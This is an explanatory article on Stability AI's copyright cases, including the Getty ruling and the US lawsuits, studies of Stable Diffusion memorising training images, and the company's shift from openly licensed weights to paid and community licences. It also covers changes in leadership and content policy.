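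The judge found on separate grounds that Stability was not responsible for downloads of version 1. Getty cited an email in which Mostaque sought support for "our cutting edge open image model", and a chat in which he planned to release it on both CompVis's and Stability's code pages. The judge took these as the statements of a collaborator, since CompVis had published the weights and Stability's website had only linked to them. Getty had expressly given up any argument that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis, so the judge decided only that Stability was not directly liable for what CompVis published.

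Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. Some generated pictures carried a smudged version of the watermark that Getty or its subsidiary iStock puts on unlicensed photographs. The judge found that Stability had infringed the iStock marks through version 1 on its own hosted services, and the Getty mark through version 2. The second finding rests on one example, an image of a Japanese temple garden. She had no evidence that a British user had got a watermark from later versions, and she called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope".

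Her reasoning on this minor point is also relevant to the misuse dispute. Stability said that users understand they are responsible for the images they prompt, as the licence provides and Mostaque had always argued. The judge accepted that users who produce abuse images commit the crime. But a user who asks for a temple garden and gets an image with another company's watermark did not choose the watermark and would not feel solely responsible for it. Blaming the user is therefore a much stronger defence for deliberate misuse than for faults that come from training.

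### Whether the weights contain copies

Getty conceded that the weights stored none of its pictures, which was important to the case. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can memorise some training images and produce nearly identical ones, mainly when a picture appears many times in the training data. Getty did not show that this had happened to any photograph it was suing over.

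Carlini, Hayes and colleagues measured how often Stable Diffusion reproduces its training images in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They chose the 350,000 images that occurred most often in the training data, gave the model each caption 500 times, and found near-copies of 109 images. That is about 0.03% of the images most likely to be memorised, so the rate across the whole collection must be far lower, although a search that uses only the original captions will miss some cases. Later in 2023, Ryan Webster showed in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* that removing duplicates only partly prevents this copying. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still reproduced some pictures largely intact, with details varied, because near-identical versions had remained in the data.

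The claim that the model is a compressed archive of photographers' work is wrong for most of them, but it may be partly right for the owner of a widely repeated picture. One proven case could be enough for a lawsuit. A week after the London ruling, a Munich court held in a case against OpenAI that song lyrics its language models had memorised were present in the weights as copies. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because only the German court had evidence of memorisation.

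Mrs Justice Smith allowed Getty to appeal. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that she thought the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and other software. She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's argument in the week of November 9, 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing. The music industry intervened in the appeal. It has an interest in the outcome because the same definition would apply to a model trained on recordings.

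The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that a win for Getty would cover only the downloadable versions of the models, leaving companies free to offer the same models to British users from servers abroad. Both versions would have been trained on the photographers' pictures in the same way, yet British copyright law would favour the hosted ones. The Biden administration's export rule, by contrast, had favoured companies that published their weights.

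### The American lawsuits

American courts can rule on the training itself where it took place in the United States. Getty has a parallel case there, and Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* notes that Getty planned to use the London court's findings of fact in it. In April 2026 the American court let most of Getty's claims proceed, which means only that those claims would be valid if Getty proves its allegations.

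The artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability in California in January 2023, together with Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt, and later added Runway. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their first complaint, but in August 2024 he allowed a revised version of the main copyright claims, including the claim that Stability had induced others to infringe by distributing the model. The artists relied on Mostaque's boast that Stability had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" them. Taken literally, that contradicts the evidence on which Stability won in London. The boast was good publicity and helped the plaintiffs, but it will count for less at trial, where the judge will hear from engineers.

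Stability's main defence to the training claims will probably be fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. The case law is unsettled. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. In September 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026), an appeals court upheld a ruling against a company that had copied material from the publisher Thomson Reuters. That company had built a legal research tool to compete with the publisher's own, which is harder to defend than an image generator. But Getty sells pictures, and since 2023 it has sold an image generator trained on licensed ones, so it can make a similar argument about competition.

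The newest case extends the dispute to Hugging Face, which hosted the weights. EVOX Productions, which photographs cars and licenses the images to dealers and websites, sued Hugging Face, Stability, Runway and DeviantArt on July 2, 2026. EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) says that LAION's dataset links to more than 100,000 EVOX photographs, although the sites of EVOX and a major licensee had instructions telling automated crawlers to keep out. It also alleges that Stability paid for LAION-5B largely to obtain training images, and cites LAION's public thanks to Stability and Hugging Face as sponsors.

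The complaint has separate counts for training, generated images, unauthorised distribution, contributing to others' infringement, and violating the law that protects copyright notices. The distribution count matters most for open models in general. If an American court decided that a set of weights contains copies of photographs, publishing the weights could itself infringe copyright, and a site hosting thousands of other people's models would have to worry about what each one had memorised.

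## How Stability moved from open release to licensed products

As of late 2026, Stability still publishes model weights. Between 2022 and 2025, it changed who could use them commercially, which images they could be used to make, and whether it could revoke permission to use them.

### The quarrel over version 1.5

In October 2022, the newest downloadable version of Stable Diffusion was 1.4, which anyone could use commercially under the OpenRAIL-M licence. Stability had promised version 1.5 for weeks but offered it only through DreamStudio, its hosted service. Daniel Jeffries, then the company's chief information officer, explained the delay in a blog post. He wrote that regulators and the public wanted Stability to do more to stop illegal and harmful uses, and that open-source AI might not survive if developers ignored these concerns.

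On October 20 Runway published version 1.5 itself, free to download and under the same licence. Stability asked Hugging Face to remove it. In a public discussion thread titled *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, reported that Stability called the model a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied there that Runway had not breached anything, since Esser of Runway and Rombach of LMU Munich had developed Stable Diffusion. He thanked Stability for "the compute donation". Stability soon withdrew its request, and the model stayed up.

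Version 1.5 continued the training of earlier versions, whose licence lets anyone who has an altered copy distribute it. Some users in the thread argued that Stability had therefore never had a case, but the licence does not require the maker of an unpublished version to hand it over. Runway's better argument was that its own researcher had helped to make the model. Stability's quick retreat suggests that paying for the computing had not given it a clear right to stop publication.

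Eshoo's letter was about a month old by then, and one commenter blamed her, adding that she had contacted "the NSA". She had written to the National Security Advisor, whose title has the same initials. The commenter was guessing from outside the company. Jeffries wrote of regulators in general, so he may well have had her letter in mind, but this is weak evidence that it caused Stability's caution. The caution achieved nothing, because a partner with its own copy of the weights released them anyway.

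### Version 2.0 and its angry users

Stability developed version 2.0 alone and published it in late November 2022. Anyone could still download it and use it commercially, under a slightly revised OpenRAIL licence. This time the company restricted the model itself by removing images that an automatic classifier flagged as sexual from the training data before training. Meyer (2022) reports in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that Mostaque justified this to users on Discord by saying a model that could generate both children and pornography was a recipe for disaster, so Stability had to give up one of them.

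His reasoning was sound, and Thiel made the same point in his 2023 study. According to The Decoder, Mostaque also told critics that they could add nudity back by fine-tuning. That was true, so the filter made abuse images harder to produce but not impossible.

Users also found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer did much. Rutkowski is a fantasy painter whose name had become popular in prompts. The cause was the new text encoder. Stability had not singled out artists' work for deletion from the training data, although many assumed it had. OpenAI's encoder in version 1 had learned to connect many artists' and celebrities' names with a particular look. Its replacement, which LAION had trained on public data, connected them much more weakly, so the image network got less guidance from a name. Mostaque was reportedly less willing to discuss whether Stability also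 welcomed the change as protection against lawsuits. That is a reasonable assumption, as Meyer thought, but a wish to avoid OpenAI's undisclosed data would also have led Stability to replace the encoder.

The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) describes users' complaints that Stability had "nerfed" the model, gamers' slang for weakening something on purpose. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a Discord group devoted to erotic images, objected that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw. Mostaque compared the model to a pizza base that people could add their own toppings to. The filter had been too strict, removing many harmless pictures of people, and Stability loosened it in version 2.1 two weeks later. Many users kept using version 1.5.

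In July 2023 Stability published SDXL, a larger and much better model, again with downloadable weights and an OpenRAIL licence that allowed commercial use. Getty and the artists had sued Stability six months earlier.

### Charging businesses

Stability changed its terms that November. It published SDXL Turbo, which can make a picture in a single denoising step, under a licence that allowed research and personal use but not commercial use. In mid-December it announced a paid membership for its main new models. Research and personal use stayed free, creators and small companies paid $20 a month for commercial rights, and large companies negotiated a price. Older models kept their existing licences.

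Mostaque told VentureBeat (2023) that Stability remained "committed to open models" and would give members at every level the code and weights, much as Meta did with its Llama language models. ETCentric's *Stability AI Is Offering Paid Membership for Commercial Users* (2023) notes that people on Reddit argued over whether a model with a fee could still be open source. It could not under the usual definition, which requires a licence to let anyone use the software for any purpose. Stability's OpenRAIL-M licence had never met that definition either, because it forbade certain uses, but the paid membership also restricted who could earn money from the models.

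By then the company badly needed income. *Instability at Stability AI*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, cites a 2023 projection of $11 million in revenue and $153 million in costs. Computing alone accounted for $99 million, according to an internal forecast described by Data Center Dynamics, and the company planned not to pay Amazon's $7 million bill for August. In *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), a former employee says Stability had long been "giving these models away for free" while it looked for revenue elsewhere.

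Intel lent the company just under $50 million in October through a note convertible into shares. Later that month Coatue, which had led the 2022 investment, demanded that Mostaque step down. Stability was spending roughly $8 million a month, according to *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023). Covering that with memberships alone would have taken 400,000 members paying $20 a month, so Stability would also have needed large companies to buy licences.

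### Mostaque's resignation

Coatue could not remove Mostaque, who told Mathews and Garfinkle that he held a majority of the votes. But staff kept leaving. Sumability's *Stable Diffusion Authors Resign as Stability AI Faces Lawsuits and Financial Struggles* reports that Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz resigned. All three had co-written the original latent diffusion paper before Stability hired them. Their departures became public in March 2024, and Mostaque resigned as chief executive and director on March 22.

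Stability AI announced that its CEO, Emad Mostaque, was leaving "to pursue decentralized AI". In posts quoted in Maginative's *Stability AI's CEO Emad Mostaque Resigns*, he wrote that "the concentration of power in AI is bad for us all" and that nobody could beat centralised AI with more centralised AI. In *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, Metz and Bergen (2024) instead stressed the quarrels with investors and the departures of senior staff.

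His stated reason fits what he had argued since 2022, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Stability was much smaller than OpenAI, so his departure did nothing to reduce concentration in AI. He also told Mathews and Garfinkle that there were "better CEOs than me to scale a business", which is probably closer to why he left that month. He had introduced the paid membership himself, so he was not leaving in protest at a retreat from openness.

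### Stable Diffusion 3 and the Community License

Stability first sold access to Stable Diffusion 3 as a hosted model in April 2024. Ekaterina (2024) recalls in *Stable Diffusion 3 is Free for Everyone* that users who had expected a download had mixed reactions. In June the company published the weights of a medium-sized version with two billion parameters but kept the largest, with eight billion, on its own servers. Personal use and research were free. Small businesses had to buy a $20 monthly licence that limited how many images they could make.

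The model-sharing site Civitai temporarily banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3 because it feared the licence gave Stability too much power over what users built. Stable Diffusion 3 also drew mangled human bodies, which many users blamed on the removal of nudity from the training data. Stability acknowledged trouble with body poses that were too rare in the training set, which is consistent with the users' explanation but does not confirm it.

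The company got new management the same month. Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive, and Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, became executive chairman. PYMNTS's *Stability AI Secures ‘Significant’ Investment, Names CEO, Executive Chairman* dates the announcement of the appointments and a new investment to June 25. The research firm Sacra puts the investment at about $80 million.

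Ten days later the new managers relaxed the terms. Stability AI's *License Update* introduced the Community License, which made the downloadable models free for research, for personal use, and for businesses with up to $1 million in annual revenue from any source. It dropped the limit on images, and Stability promised never to ask users to delete their images or fine-tuned models as long as they followed the licence and its use policy. Larger businesses needed an Enterprise licence at a negotiated price.

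The company called this a return to its "core open source principles". *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*, a complaint posted on Hugging Face, objected that a revenue limit breaks those principles. The objection was correct, but the licence was more generous than the membership it replaced. In October 2024 Stability published Stable Diffusion 3.5 under the new licence, including a version with about eight billion parameters. Its best image model was available for download for the first time since SDXL.

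Stability then restricted what people could make with its models. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since July 31 of that year, forbids content relating to sexual acts, including legal content that shows only fictional adults. The ban covers people who run the weights on their own computers under the newer licences. The policy could not change the terms for version 1, because Stability's partners had irrevocably granted the original OpenRAIL-M licence, which had no general ban on pornography.

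Stability cannot see what people generate at home, but it can put pressure on websites. Civitai removed the affected models from its online image generator and took down fewer than 6,000 sexual or otherwise mature images. It also withdrew 563 fine-tuned models and other add-ons from the generator but left them available for download. These numbers are small for such a large site, which suggests that people who wanted this material were using older versions of Stable Diffusion or other companies' models. The policy therefore probably protected Stability's reputation more than it reduced pornography.

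The table compares the first release with the newest image model that Stability offers for download.

| | Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Download of weights | Open to anyone | Open to anyone who accepts the terms |
| Commercial use | Free for all | Free up to $1 million in annual revenue, with registration; paid above that |
| Legal pornography | Not on the list of forbidden uses | Forbidden |
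| Withdrawal of permission | Irrevocable grant | Revocable if the user breaks the terms |
| Use in building a new foundation model | Allowed, if the same use restrictions carry over | Forbidden |

### A supplier to the entertainment industry

Under Akkaraju, Stability has looked for customers among studios, record labels and advertisers. The film director James Cameron joined its board, and the advertising group WPP invested. Dina (2026) reports in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model* that Universal Music agreed in October 2025 to develop music tools with Stability, and that Warner Music announced a partnership the following month.

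On August 25, 2026, Stability AI (2026) announced that it had raised $76 million from investors including Universal, Warner, Sony Music and the games publisher Electronic Arts. That brought the total raised under Akkaraju to $232 million. The company did not disclose its valuation. Coatue invested again, and its co-founder Thomas Laffont joined the board, less than three years after the firm had demanded Mostaque's removal.

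Stability's current homepage advertises an "enterprise-ready creative partner", but the company still offers models for download. Its *Select a license* page lists four offerings under the free Community License: the Stable Diffusion 3.5 models, SDXL Turbo, Stable Fast 3D (which generates 3D objects), and Stable Audio 3.0. The newest image model on that list is two years old. Stable Audio 3.0, a family of music models released in 2026, is the best sign that Stability still intends to publish new work. The company says it trained these models on "fully licensed data".

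Stability AI's *Stable Safety* still calls the company's approach "open-first". That is a fair description of how the company distributes many of its models, but its business now depends on companies that pay for licences, custom training and hosted services.

### Money, safety pressure or lawsuits

Jeffries attributed the delay of version 1.5 to pressure over safety. That explanation fits much better than money, which cannot explain the delay because Stability had closed its $101 million investment round on September 19, 2022, a month before the quarrel. Pressure over safety also better explains the sexual-content filter in version 2.0. Stability may simply have had more to lose from a scandal once it was worth $1 billion, but it would still have been responding to pressure over misuse.

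The paid licences seem to have been intended mainly to raise money. Stability introduced them when it was short of cash, and they charged businesses while leaving the weights free for private individuals. A company worried mainly about abuse images would have done nearly the opposite, because the people who make them at home do not need commercial rights. The 2024 revenue threshold also fits this explanation, since it limits charges to companies that can afford them.

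Lawsuits are the weakest explanation for the licence changes. After Getty and the artists sued in January 2023, Stability published SDXL on open terms, and it published Stable Diffusion 3.5 while both cases were still running. A revenue limit is also no defence against a claim over training data. Copyright probably had more influence on the company's choice of training data. Mathews and Garfinkle report that Ed Newton-Rex, the head of its audio team, left in 2023 because he objected to its approach to copyright. Three years later Stability was advertising licensed training data for its music models, and the big labels were shareholders. The labels probably wouldn't have invested if those models had been trained on their songs without permission.

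The 2025 ban on sexual content is harder to explain. The policy also forbids social scoring, predicting crimes from personal traits, and inferring emotions at work, a list that closely follows the European Union's AI Act. The policy took effect two days before the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply. Legal compliance was therefore probably one reason for the revision, but the Act does not ban legal pornography. Stability more likely banned sexual content because its new customers would not want their brands associated with it.

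### What the original researchers did instead

Rombach, Blattmann, Esser and Lorenz were among the founders of Black Forest Labs, a German company that introduced its FLUX.1 image models in three versions in August 2024. Anyone could download the fastest, schnell, and use it for any purpose under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence. People could also download the stronger dev version, but had to buy a licence for commercial use. The company kept the best version, pro, on its own servers and those of its partners, and charged for each image.

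Stability's licence terms depend mainly on the size of the customer, while those of Black Forest Labs also depend on the quality of the model. A large company can use FLUX.1 schnell for free but would have to pay for Stable Diffusion 3.5. A hobbyist can download Stability's best published image model but cannot get the weights of FLUX.1 pro under any public licence. By Mostaque's original argument, Black Forest Labs is a gatekeeper for its strongest model, though it is freer than Stability with its weakest.

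Sacra's *Stability AI moves to usage-based monetization* finds that Stability and Black Forest Labs both combine open weights with usage fees and licences, and that Black Forest Labs has had more success winning large, multi-year contracts. The researchers behind Black Forest Labs had built the model that Mostaque used to argue for open release, but once they had their own company to pay for, they too kept their best work closed. Stability's change is therefore unlikely to have resulted only from Mostaque's poor management, since training is expensive and a company that gives away its best model has to find something else to sell.

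### Mostaque since leaving

Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle in March 2024 that he would work on models for particular countries and scientific fields, and on "the protocols and infrastructure to pull them together". He then founded Intelligent Internet, which has published open medical models and software for AI agents. In his 2025 book *The Last Economy*, he warns that a few owners of AI could dominate economic life and argues for AI that serves ordinary people and is under their control.

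Mostaque still objects to gatekeepers, but his remedy has changed. In 2022 he thought one company could weaken the large laboratories by publishing its weights. His later plans also try to spread out computing and ownership. This is a better answer to the problem he described, because people who can only download weights still depend on whoever pays to train the next model. It is also much harder to carry out, and Intelligent Internet has yet to produce anything that spread as widely as Stable Diffusion did in its first few weeks.
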